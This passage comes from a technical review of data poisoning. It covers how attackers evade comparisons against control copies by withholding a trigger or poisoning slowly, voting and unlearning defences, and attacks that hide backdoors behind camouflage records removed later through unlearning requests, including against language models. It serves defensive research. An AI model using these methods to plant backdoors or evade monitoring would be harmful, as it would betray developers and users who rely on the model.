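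| CIFAR-10, graphics processor (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | Only rounding in the hardware | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | Starting parameters, data order and random image changes | 5.7% |
| ImageNet (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | Same as above | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | Only rounding in a software library | 10.5% |
| Nine chemistry datasets (Prastalo and Jablonka) | Random resampling of the training data | 8.0% to 21.8% |

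In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one starting parameter by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one network's accuracy was 41.27% and the other's was 30.85%, though both ended at about 90%. In repeated tests, a one-bit change made the finished models differ about as much as completely new starting parameters did.

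Two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual items. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) reports an average accuracy gap of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two models, even where they disagreed on a fifth of the test items. The models' resampled training sets had only about 40% of the original records in common. A vetted copy might share much more of its data with the running model, so these figures may overstate how much the two would differ without poisoning.

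Developers can now remove the rounding differences from training by making it deterministic, so that repeated runs give identical bits. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

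*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining, even on a different type of processor, and check that the result matches exactly. Training ran at about a fifth of the normal speed. A replay would expose a backdoor planted through undisclosed data, because the published data would not reproduce the published model. Poison in the published data would go undetected, because the replay would train on it too and the results would still match.

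A vetted copy can differ from the running model even when training is deterministic. Leaving out a single record normally changes the parameters by more than one bit, and the two models can end up as far apart as any two trained separately. A 0% threshold is therefore practical only if both copies train on the same data, in which case both also learn any poison in that data.

A developer could reduce the divergence that occurs without poisoning by splitting the vetted copy from the running model more recently. Summers and Dinneen found that the later in training they introduced a difference between models, the more alike the final models were, although waiting until 50 of 500 passes had little effect. But a recently split copy retains all the poison that arrived before the split.

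Averaging is another option. Prastalo and Jablonka reduced disagreement by 40% to 54% by replacing each model with the average of five, each trained on its own resample of the training data. This takes five times the training compute and still leaves the divergence well above zero.

### A backdoor that waits

Suppose a spam filter contains a working backdoor, its control copy doesn't, and the trigger appears in one message per million. In 100,000 comparisons, the expected number of disagreements due to the backdoor is

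100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1

The sample has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one triggered message. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need about 3 million comparisons.

If the two models also disagree on 5.7% of messages for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, those 3 million comparisons would include about 171,000 such disagreements and perhaps three caused by the backdoor, too few to notice in the total. An attacker can also withhold the trigger until the day of the attack, so no amount of earlier monitoring on ordinary messages would find the backdoor.

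More common effects can also escape notice. In 100,000 comparisons, an honest divergence rate of 5.7% produces about 5,700 disagreements, and that number typically varies by about 73 from sampling alone. An alert set at three times that variation above the average would need about 220 extra disagreements. If a competitor's newsletters make up 0.1% of the mail, an attack that gets all of them marked as spam adds at most 100. A larger sample would reduce the sampling variation in the rate, but the honest rate itself varied by 0.18 percentage points between training runs in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, more than the 0.1 points the attack could add.

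### How to get more from the comparison

The comparison can still be useful if the developer does more than count disagreements on ordinary inputs.

One option is to compare the two models on every message before delivering it, and send those on which they disagree to a slower check. The system would then hold the first message with the trigger, however rare the trigger is, provided the control copy doesn't contain the backdoor. If the models disagree on 5.7% of messages, the slower check would receive 5,700 of every 100,000. That is too many for people to read, but another automatic filter could handle them. Checking every message fits Taddeo and colleagues' insistence on constant monitoring better than checking a daily sample does, and the extra processing is easier to justify for a power grid than for an email service.

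The developer could also give less weight to disagreements on difficult inputs, because models disagree more often on these even without poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models disagreed on 2.6% of the images that a model classified correctly and 53.8% of those it got wrong. The pattern is even clearer when the parameters are identical. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that processing text in batches of 32 instead of alone changed 62 of 32,640 token choices. All 62 came from the 4.3% of choices where the model's two highest-scoring tokens were nearly tied. Ignoring near-ties would have removed every false alarm in that test.

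A backdoor that produces confident wrong answers would still be visible after this adjustment. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that separately trained models also varied considerably in their confidence in the same answer, so the adjustment should work less well for such models.

For language models, comparing decisions, such as whether an agent tries to download and run a script, makes more sense than comparing wording. A single changed token can alter everything that follows, and in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on maths problems, 53.8% of whole answers differed between the two batch sizes.

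Because the trigger is rare, the provider could plant test inputs instead of waiting for it to appear. Taddeo and colleagues already want the provider to stage attacks on the clone. It could run the same tests on both models, using possible triggers from the recent stream. Suppose it lists 10,000 phrases that have recently become more common and adds each to the same 100 trusted messages, which takes a million comparisons. For an ordinary phrase, the models would disagree on about six of the 100 messages. For a trigger that works half the time, they would disagree on about 50, far more than chance would explain.

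Some alarms would still be false, because the running model may have learned something true about a new phrase that the control copy hasn't seen. The test also misses any trigger that isn't on the list. If the trigger is a combination of two phrases, there are about 50 million pairs to test, and checking each on 100 messages takes 5 billion comparisons.

Staged release limits the harm while these tests continue. The developer gives an update to 1% of users, keeps the previous version running for everyone else, and compares the two on the same inputs before extending the update. The previous version is a frozen copy only one update old, so training on clean data has had little time to make the two differ. The comparison works well against indiscriminate poisoning that arrives in one update, but it is weak against poison that builds up over many updates, since each version differs only slightly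 from the last. It is also weak against an attacker who waits for the full release before using the trigger.

### Official guidance and law

Recent official texts call for monitoring, but in more general terms than Taddeo and colleagues do. NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary reference work on attacks against machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, notes that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy. But it considers stopping the attack during training preferable to detecting it at testing or deployment. For targeted poisoning, which it describes as especially hard to defend against, it suggests access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from.

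In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend tracking data sources, using hashes and digital signatures, and continuously monitoring a system's performance. They also say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. This may be a reasonable first guess, but a developer who relied on it would miss the slow "boiling frog" attack.

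Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks throughout their life. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not require a control copy or set a threshold for divergence from one.

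Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

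Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. The amended EU AI Act no longer requires the European Commission to impose a binding template for these plans, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, the systems for which Taddeo and colleagues most wanted a control copy.

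## Limiting and repairing the damage from poison that gets through

Some poison will get past all these checks, and the developer may detect it late or never. They can prepare by keeping clean versions of the model to return to, or by designing the system so that a few bad records can't change its answers. Otherwise, the developer has to remove the poison's effects from the trained model.

### Quarantine and rollback

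In a quarantine, the developer holds new data for a fixed time before training on it. If the alarm comes D updates after the first poison arrives and the quarantine lasts Q updates, the number of contaminated updates is

max(0, D − Q)

A quarantine of 50 updates would keep out all the poison if the alarm took 40 updates to go off, but the model would always be 50 updates out of date. A quarantine works only with alarms that don't depend on the model having trained on the data, such as an intake check or news that someone has hacked a data source. It doesn't work with an alarm based on the running model's errors, because those errors start to rise only when the quarantine ends.

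If poison reaches the model, the developer can roll back to a checkpoint saved before the attack. Without quarantine, a developer who saves a checkpoint every C updates must discard the D contaminated updates and up to C − 1 clean ones before them. With a checkpoint every ten updates, the spam filter whose errors set off a CUSUM alarm on the sixth poisoned update would have at most 15 updates discarded. An attacker who raised the error by only a quarter of a standard deviation would delay the alarm to 139 updates on average, and rolling back after that many could discard up to 148. The developer can train on the discarded clean records again, but only after separating them from the poison.

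To choose a checkpoint, the developer has to estimate when the attack began. CUSUM's estimate is the first update after the running sum was last at zero, which in the spam example is correctly update 4. In a slow attack, however, the sum keeps falling back to zero, so the estimate will usually be too late and the restored checkpoint may already contain poison. Going back further is safer but requires more storage. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes. Twenty checkpoints, each about twice as old as the one before, would reach back about half a million updates.

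The developer could also leave the model alone and let clean data correct it. Whether this works depends on the attack. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse a very simple learner that estimates the average of a stream. Without their added defences, its update is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ

where zₜ is the new record and η the learning rate. If a share ε of the records is poison that lies Δ away from the true average, the expected error after D updates is

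εΔ × [1 − (1 − η)ᴰ]

With η = 0.01, the error reaches 10% of its maximum after 10 updates, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Once the poison stops, the error shrinks at the same rate, so 37% of it remains after 100 clean updates and less than 1% after 460. This learner recovers without help because every clean record moves the estimate back toward the correct value. A backdoor may last much longer, because clean records don't contain the trigger and so do little to correct the model's response to it.

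Rollback also can't reverse decisions that people or machines have already made using the poisoned model. When every version goes into service immediately, it is better to limit in advance what a poisoned record can do.

### Outvoting the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the damage from poison without identifying it. As in SISA, the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data, and the models vote on every input. The developer assigns each record to a part by hashing its content. An added record therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote per input.

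Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 60 votes for "deer", 30 for "truck" and 10 for other answers. At worst, one poisoned record turns a "deer" vote into a "truck" vote and narrows the gap by two. After 15 such records the vote is 45 to 45. A fixed rule settles ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a list. The number of added records that the answer is certain to withstand is

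r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In this example r is 15 if "deer" comes first in the list and 14 if "truck" does.

Deleting a record also affects only one model, but altering one can affect two, because the new version may have a different hash and move to another part. The same vote is therefore certain to withstand 15 additions or deletions but only seven alterations. Levine and Feizi also give a variant that defends against attackers who only flip labels. Each model trains on all the images but sees the labels for only one part, so it has more to learn from.

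The guarantee is much stronger for easy tasks. Levine and Feizi could certify the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. If a model needs n records to learn a task, a dataset of N records can supply about N/n useful models, so fewer models can vote on a harder task. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, no defence can beat this one by more than a constant factor, provided that the voting models learn from as little data as possible.

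In a stream, the guarantee also weakens over time, because it covers the total number of poisoned records the models have trained on. An attacker who adds one record a day could use up a margin of 15 records in about two weeks, unless the developer retrains the models without old data.

Voting would be hard to apply to large language models. Each of 100 models would learn from only 1% of the text, and every query would have to run all 100. But backdoors might need far more poison than the certificate assumes. The certificate assumes that one record can corrupt a whole model, whereas the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments needed about 250 documents per model. To overturn a 60 to 30 vote, an attacker would have to plant such a backdoor in 16 models, using about 4,000 documents. The attacker would also have to predict the hash to get those documents into the right models.

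### A ceiling for attackers who adapt

Steinhardt and colleagues' ceiling on the damage from poison applies to a fixed dataset. In a stream, the attacker can watch the model learn and choose each poisoned record in response. Bose and colleagues developed what they believe is the first general method for calculating a ceiling in this case. In their setting, each record is poison with probability ε and clean otherwise. The attacker sees every version of the parameters θ and may send any record within a fixed size limit. They try to raise the average harm ℓ(θ) over an endless run.

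The calculation starts with any function λ that assigns a number to each possible set of parameters. If θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update, the average harm can't exceed the highest value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters θ and all poison records that the attacker may send. E is the average over what the next record might be. The proof relies on the changes in λ cancelling out. From the first version of the model to the last, they add up to the difference between the last value of λ and the first, which becomes negligible when divided by a very long run. The average harm therefore equals the average of the whole expression, and an average can't exceed the highest value. A poor choice of λ gives a ceiling that is true but too high to be useful, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the lowest ceiling.

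Bose and colleagues use these ceilings to design learners that resist poison. A slower learning rate, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, or random noise in each update may lower the ceiling, but can also make the learner less accurate on clean data. The developer doesn't know the clean data in advance, so the method tunes these settings on related tasks. For example, they tuned a classifier on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested it on 1 and 7. When poison made up 1% to 5% of the stream, none of the three kinds of attack they tried on image classifiers exceeded the ceiling. They also tested a linear model that predicts how people would rate the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, and poorly chosen settings left it vulnerable.

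The calculations cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The ceiling is on the long-run average, so the model could do much worse for a short period. A developer whose neural network has already learned from poison needs to repair it.

### Unlearning poison that the developer has found

Approximate unlearning takes much less compute than retraining, but it may not fully repair a poisoned model even when the developer knows which records were poisoned. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions. Each received the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. The models were a CIFAR-10 image classifier and the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language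 model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. None of the methods could undo every kind of poisoning.

The attacks included indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning that made the classifier mislabel particular images, and a backdoor that changed the language model's classification of reviews containing a chosen word. Pawelczyk and colleagues also invented a harmless poison that works as a tracer. They added faint random noise to some training records and kept a copy of the noise. Training leaves a slight correlation between the noise and the model's gradients on the original, noise-free records. If unlearning has worked, the stored noise should correlate with the gradients no more than fresh noise does. Most methods did well on a standard test that uses a record's loss to guess whether the model trained on it, but the tracer showed that none had fully removed the poison.

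The next table shows the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning, with the full 10% compute budget for unlearning.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| More training on the retain set | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy to depart from the original on the forget set | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
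| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Three of the treatments left the model worse than before, while ordinary training on the retain set came closest to full retraining. But that training typically failed against targeted poison and the tracer, even when the model's overall accuracy was good. Gradient ascent had some success against both in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Testing a method on one attack would therefore show little about how well it works against another.

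Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons for these failures. The first is that poisoned records move the parameters further than the same number of random clean records, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poison can move the parameters in directions that clean data doesn't affect. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and clean data affects only a. If poison has moved b from 0 to 5, further clean training never moves it back, because the gradient on clean data is zero along b. Unlearning then has to use the poisoned records themselves, as gradient ascent does, without damaging the rest of the model.

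Tests on linear models, where the best parameters can be calculated exactly, supported both explanations. Deep networks are more complicated, so the explanations remain plausible hypotheses there. Results were also uneven in *MUBox* (2025), which compared methods on an image classifier after label flipping and backdoor attacks, again with all the poison known. Success varied greatly with the attack and its settings. Under label flipping, a method that pushes many parameters to zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and preserving accuracy. Another method, PGU, maintained accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

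### When some of the poison is still hidden

A developer will rarely find all the poison, so even full retraining can fail to remove a backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned images and the developer found 100, retraining without those 100 still uses the other 400, which may be enough to plant the backdoor again.

The usual definition of unlearning takes retraining without the forget set as its standard, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should be reserved for methods that aim at that standard. By this definition, if the forget set contains only the known poison, a perfect unlearning method would preserve the backdoor that the hidden poison supports. Repairing the model therefore requires a different aim, which is to remove the behaviour that the whole attack created, using the known poison as a sample of the attack.

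Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, pursue this aim by improving on their earlier method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). SSD estimates how important each parameter is to the model's outputs on the known poison and on the training data as a whole. It shrinks a parameter if its importance for the poison is more than α times its importance for the training data. If α is 10, a parameter with an importance of 8 for the poison and 0.5 for the training data has a ratio of 16, so SSD can divide it by 16. A parameter with importances of 3 and 2 stays as it is. SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from poison hidden there. The hidden poison does count towards the average importance for the training data, but its share is too small to matter much.

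SSD sometimes damages parameters that the model needs, because errors in its importance estimates produce misleading ratios. Potion calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values. Its new method for choosing α lowers α step by step until accuracy on the known poison, judged by the attacker's labels, has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Accuracy on the training data is a poor guide for choosing α, because after a successful repair the model stops predicting the false labels on the hidden poison, which counts as a loss of accuracy.

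Schoepf and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images marked by a trigger, a small patch of white pixels. The developer had identified between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, or just one. "Poison healed" in the table is accuracy on test images with the trigger, relative to a model retrained without any of the poison. The middle columns are averages over the tests in which the developer had identified at least 10% of the poisoned images.

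| Method | Poison healed | Change in accuracy on clean images, in points | Poison healed with one image known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% |

Retraining's average of 40.68% includes the tests in which the developer knew about all the poison. Retraining is the ideal repair in those tests, so it does worse than 40.68% when much of the poison is hidden. Potion was also faster, taking 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, while retraining took 141 seconds.

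Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same problem with retraining in a more recent experiment. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and assumed that the developer had identified a tenth of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images barely changed the attack success rate, which stayed between 76% and 100% depending on the trigger. Their one-layer edit suppressed the attack but left the trigger stored in earlier layers. Schoepf and colleagues judged Potion by the model's answers, so a trigger could have survived inside their repaired models too.

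For two of the three triggers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues got better results by finding the hidden poison and retraining than by editing the layer. A partial repair may still be useful while the developer searches for the rest.

### From detection to repair

Thota and Nilizadeh combine detection with unlearning by applying gradient ascent to the records that their influence-based detector flags. On average, this recovered 85.3% of the models' original behaviour, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. The poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences instead of summarizing in their own words, and unlearning reversed 94% to 96% of that change. The summaries' word overlap with reference summaries, a standard measure of quality, fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

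In tests, attackers who knew about the defence reduced recovery only to between 78% and 82%. Some of these attackers built poison with only moderate influence, mixed two kinds of harm, disguised the gradients or spread the poison over many batches.

These results are much better than those for gradient ascent in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, but the two studies measured different things. Thota and Nilizadeh's poison used no trigger and changed the tone, accuracy or fairness of summaries generally, so the harm was visible in ordinary output. Their results don't show that gradient ascent would remove a backdoor or a targeted attack on a few inputs.

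Attackers can also exploit an unlearning tool if outsiders can request removals. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack that stays hidden until the attacker asks the developer to remove some of the records. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that makes removal slow and computationally intensive.

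## How unlearning requests are used to attack a model

A poisoned unlearning request is designed so that carrying it out harms the model or activates an attack. It may name data the model never trained on, unaltered data, records that take a lot of computation to remove, or the camouflage records that the attacker planted earlier. The contents of the request determine which checks can work. For example, comparing a request with the stored training data can expose a record that was never there, but the attacker's camouflage records will match.

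### Data the model never trained on

Unlearning methods generally assume that every record in the forget set was in the training data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They took 10 to 100 training images, altered them slightly, and submitted the altered versions for removal from image classifiers by gradient ascent. In the worst cases, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet. Requests to remove the same number of unaltered training images left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 87% to 88%.

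Gradient ascent allows this because it takes a step based on whatever records the request contains. The step roughly reverses some of what the model learned from those records if it trained on them, but otherwise it is just an update whose direction the attacker has chosen. In these tests a single step was enough because each request fitted into one batch.

Huang and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model in which the effect is easy to follow. The model is a vector h, and it classifies a record x by the sign of h · x. Training adds up all the records, each multiplied by its label y, which is +1 or −1. Unlearning subtracts the same terms for the forget set. With an honest request, the result is exactly h_R, the model trained on the retain set alone. If the attacker submits x + δ in place of each x, the result is

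h′ = h_R − Σ yδ

The attacker chooses every δ so that yδ points in the same direction as h_R and has length ε. With m altered records, the subtraction shortens h_R by mε. Once mε exceeds the length of h_R, the vector points the opposite way and the model gets the retained records wrong. If each record has a length of about 1 and far more dimensions than there are records, the length of h_R is about √n for n retained records. With 10,000 retained records, that length is about 100, so 201 altered records would be enough at an ε of 0.5.

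An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate the most harmful alterations directly. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't know the parameters and could only measure the loss after each trial request. On CIFAR-10, these attackers' requests lowered test accuracy by an average of 36 points with ten images and 10 points with 100 images. (The paper's abstract gives a final accuracy of 8.5% for this attack, which conflicts with its detailed results, where the largest drop is 38 points.) Even this attack requires unusual access, because a search might take 1,000 steps with at least two trial removals in each, and few real services would allow that.

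More realistically, the attacker prepares the request on a similar model of their own. Ten images prepared this way lowered accuracy on the retained data by 48 points on average, though 100 images lowered it by less than 4. When the attacker knew the parameters, mixing in ordinary training steps on the retained data gave almost no protection.

Retraining from scratch is immune to this kind of request, because deleting a record that isn't in the dataset changes nothing.

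### The attacker's own camouflage records

Retraining offers no such protection against an attacker who plants records before training and later asks for some of them back. The attack that Di and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. The attacker adds poison records and camouflage records to the training data.
2. The developer trains on everything. The camouflage records counteract the poison, so the model behaves normally.
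3. The attacker asks the developer to unlearn the camouflage records.
4. The developer complies, and the poison takes effect.

The paper's example is a social media platform that uses a model to block unsafe images. An attacker wants the model to classify one damaging image of a politician as safe, but not until just before an election. Ordinary poison would take effect as soon as the developer released the model, whereas camouflage lets the attacker choose when the attack starts.

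The cancellation is exact in one simple case. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the loss is linear:

ℓ = −y f(x, θ)

Here f(x, θ) is the model's score for record x. For each poison record (x, y), the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, (x, −y). The two losses add up to

−y f(x, θ) + y f(x, θ) = 0

If the poison has the label +1 and the model gives it a score of 2, the two losses are −2 and +2. The losses sum to zero whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is also zero and the pair has no effect on training. After the developer removes the copy, only the poison's loss, −f(x, θ), remains. Retraining reduces that loss by raising the model's score for x, as the attacker intended.

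This version is easy to catch, because a developer can search for identical records with opposite labels. Such records also don't cancel exactly under the losses that neural networks use. For networks, Di and colleagues altered ordinary images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and left their labels correct. They adjusted the poison images until training on them moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label. They adjusted the camouflage images to match training on the target image with its correct label.

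The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with about 300 poison images and 300 camouflage images in a training set of 50,000. They ran five trials for each network and carried out the removal by retraining from scratch.

| Network | Trials in which the model misclassified the target after removal | Of these, trials in which it was right before removal |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 3 |
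| ResNet-18 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 1 |

The last column counts complete successes. Camouflage was the weaker part of the attack, especially on the last two networks, where the model usually misclassified the target from the start. Overall accuracy changed little in most cases, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack.

The attacker can improve these odds by trying out sets of planted images on their own machine and submitting only one that works. At a success rate of 20%, ten tries would produce at least one working set 89% of the time. But this requires a model that closely resembles the developer's. The attacker in these experiments could compute gradients on a trained model, for instance by having the training data, and usually knew the network's design. Attacks on larger images also needed more planted images. On two ten-class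 subsets of ImageNet, planted images made up about 13% of the training data, and the model misclassified the target after removal in only 25% to 50% of trials.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced BAU, an attack that requires no access to the model or to anyone else's training data. In its simplest form, the attacker picks one image and makes 20 slightly noisy copies. Five have a wrong label and act as poison, and the other 15 have the correct label and act as camouflage. (On CIFAR-10, ten camouflage copies were enough.) The correctly labelled copies outnumber the mislabelled ones, so the model learns the right answer for that image. Once the developer removes the correctly labelled copies, only the mislabelled ones are left. On all four image sets tested, the attack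 success rate was 0% before removal and 100% after it.

A second version plants a backdoor triggered by a white square. It takes 50 to 300 poison images and 100 to 600 camouflage images. Zhang and colleagues removed the camouflage in ten equal batches and retrained the model after each one. The table gives the attack success rate as the camouflage was removed.

| Share of camouflage removed | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
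|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 22.1% |
| 80% | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| 100% | 77.7% | 78.0% |

Most of the rise came in the second half, so a developer who tested the model after the first few requests might see nothing unusual. Two backdoor scanners also failed to find the backdoor before any removal, apparently in tests of this version. The trigger hardly worked at that stage, so there was little for them to detect.

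SISA makes BAU harder because it spreads the planted records over several models. With nine shards, the trigger attack on CIFAR-10 needed 1,500 poison and 1,000 camouflage images, compared with 300 and 100 for a single model. The sharding also lowered accuracy by about nine points.

UBA-Inf, from 2024, starts with an existing backdoor and uses influence scores to design camouflage that suppresses it. The attacker calculates those scores on a substitute model, which takes extra data to train. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) needs no substitute model. To make the camouflage, the attacker adds random noise to images that contain the trigger and labels them correctly. On CIFAR-10, with four different triggers, the attack success rate was 98% to 100% with poison alone and 17% to 19% with camouflage. If the developer removed all the camouflage by exact unlearning, the model would be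 equivalent to one trained with poison alone, so the success rate should return to 98% to 100%.

ReVeil's attacker makes up for the lack of knowledge by planting a large amount of data, with five camouflage images for each poison image. Depending on how much poison the trigger needed, the planted images came to between 6% and 60% of the clean data. At 60%, they made up more than a third of the whole training set, which is more than most outsiders could supply.

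### Camouflage with correct labels

The poison in BAU and ReVeil has wrong labels, which an inspector might notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li et al., July 2026) describes a backdoor attack in which every planted record keeps its correct label. One neural network generates a faint trigger for each image, and another generates the camouflage. The attacker trains both networks by repeatedly simulating the attack, including the unlearning, on a surrogate model. The trigger generator learns to produce triggers that work only after unlearning. The camouflage generator learns to produce images whose gradients oppose the trigger's effect.

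They compared their attack with UBA-Inf on CIFAR-10, using correctly labelled poison for both. The table gives the attack success rate before and after three kinds of unlearning. PUMA is an approximate method that estimates the influence of the removed records and reweights the remaining ones to compensate.

| Unlearning method | Zhao and colleagues, before | After | UBA-Inf, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
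| SISA | 8.9% | 89.0% | 14.7% | 89.3% |
| PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 17.4% | 84.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% | 17.4% | 54.1% |

The attacker planted 500 poison images and 1,500 camouflage images but requested the unlearning of only 250 camouflage images. The attack also worked when the surrogate model had a different design from the real model, or when the attacker practiced on it with a different unlearning method.

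The SISA result is hard to reconcile with another of their tests. Because SISA retrains, the final model should behave as if the 250 removed camouflage images had never been in its training data. That leaves 1,250, or 2.5 for each poison image. Yet a model trained from the start with two camouflage images per poison image had an attack success rate of only 21.8%. Perhaps the 250 removed images accounted for most of the suppression of the attack, or splitting the data into two shards made a difference.

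A strong effect from a few records is less surprising with gradient ascent, because the method can do more than undo the camouflage. It pushes the model away from the correct labels on images that resemble triggered ones. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.4% to 83.2%. Removing the same number of clean images caused a comparable loss, so a developer couldn't use a drop in accuracy to tell this request from an honest one.

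### Requests for unaltered data

Camouflage records are unusual because the attacker has to design them. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack called UNCLEAN in which the unlearning request, by contrast, contains only ordinary images with correct labels. The attacker still has to poison the training data, and in the main tests about 5% of it was poisoned.

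Suppose the attacker wants images with a trigger to be classified as "deer". They add a faint trigger to some deer and truck images and label both correctly. Because the trigger appears with both labels, the model learns only a weak link between it and "deer". The attacker then asks the developer to unlearn clean versions of the truck images. As the model forgets what trucks look like, the link between the trigger and "truck" weakens, and the model starts to classify images with the trigger as "deer".

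On CIFAR-10, five approximate unlearning methods raised the attack success rate from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%. The starting rate is much higher than in the best camouflage attacks, so the developer has a better chance of noticing the backdoor early. Arazzi and colleagues did not test full retraining. All five methods left the model unable to recognise most of the images chosen for unlearning, and the attack may depend on such thorough forgetting.

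Zhao and colleagues object that an honest request could include only records that the requester had submitted and the developer had trained on, whereas UNCLEAN's request isn't limited in this way. When they limited it to training data, gradient ascent raised the success rate from 21.3% to only 39.5%. But the original version reached only 41.7% in their tests, so the limit explains little of the difference between their results and the published ones.

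An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine training images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. The error on the retained data was normally 3.8%, but for the worst set it was 30.9%. Full retraining was much less sensitive to which images were removed. To exploit the worst case, an attacker would need the right to request that those ten images be unlearned.

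In Ma and colleagues' 2024 attack, the attacker avoids the problem of ownership by planting the valuable records and later asking for their removal. These records would score better than ordinary data on a test for negative impact. The request would also match the stored records exactly, because the attacker doesn't need to alter anything after training.

### Legitimate requests to a language model

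*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related attack on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The request names an entity, such as a person or a brand, and the provider makes the model unlearn what it knows about that entity. The attacker wants to damage the model's knowledge of a different entity that they can't ask the provider to remove.

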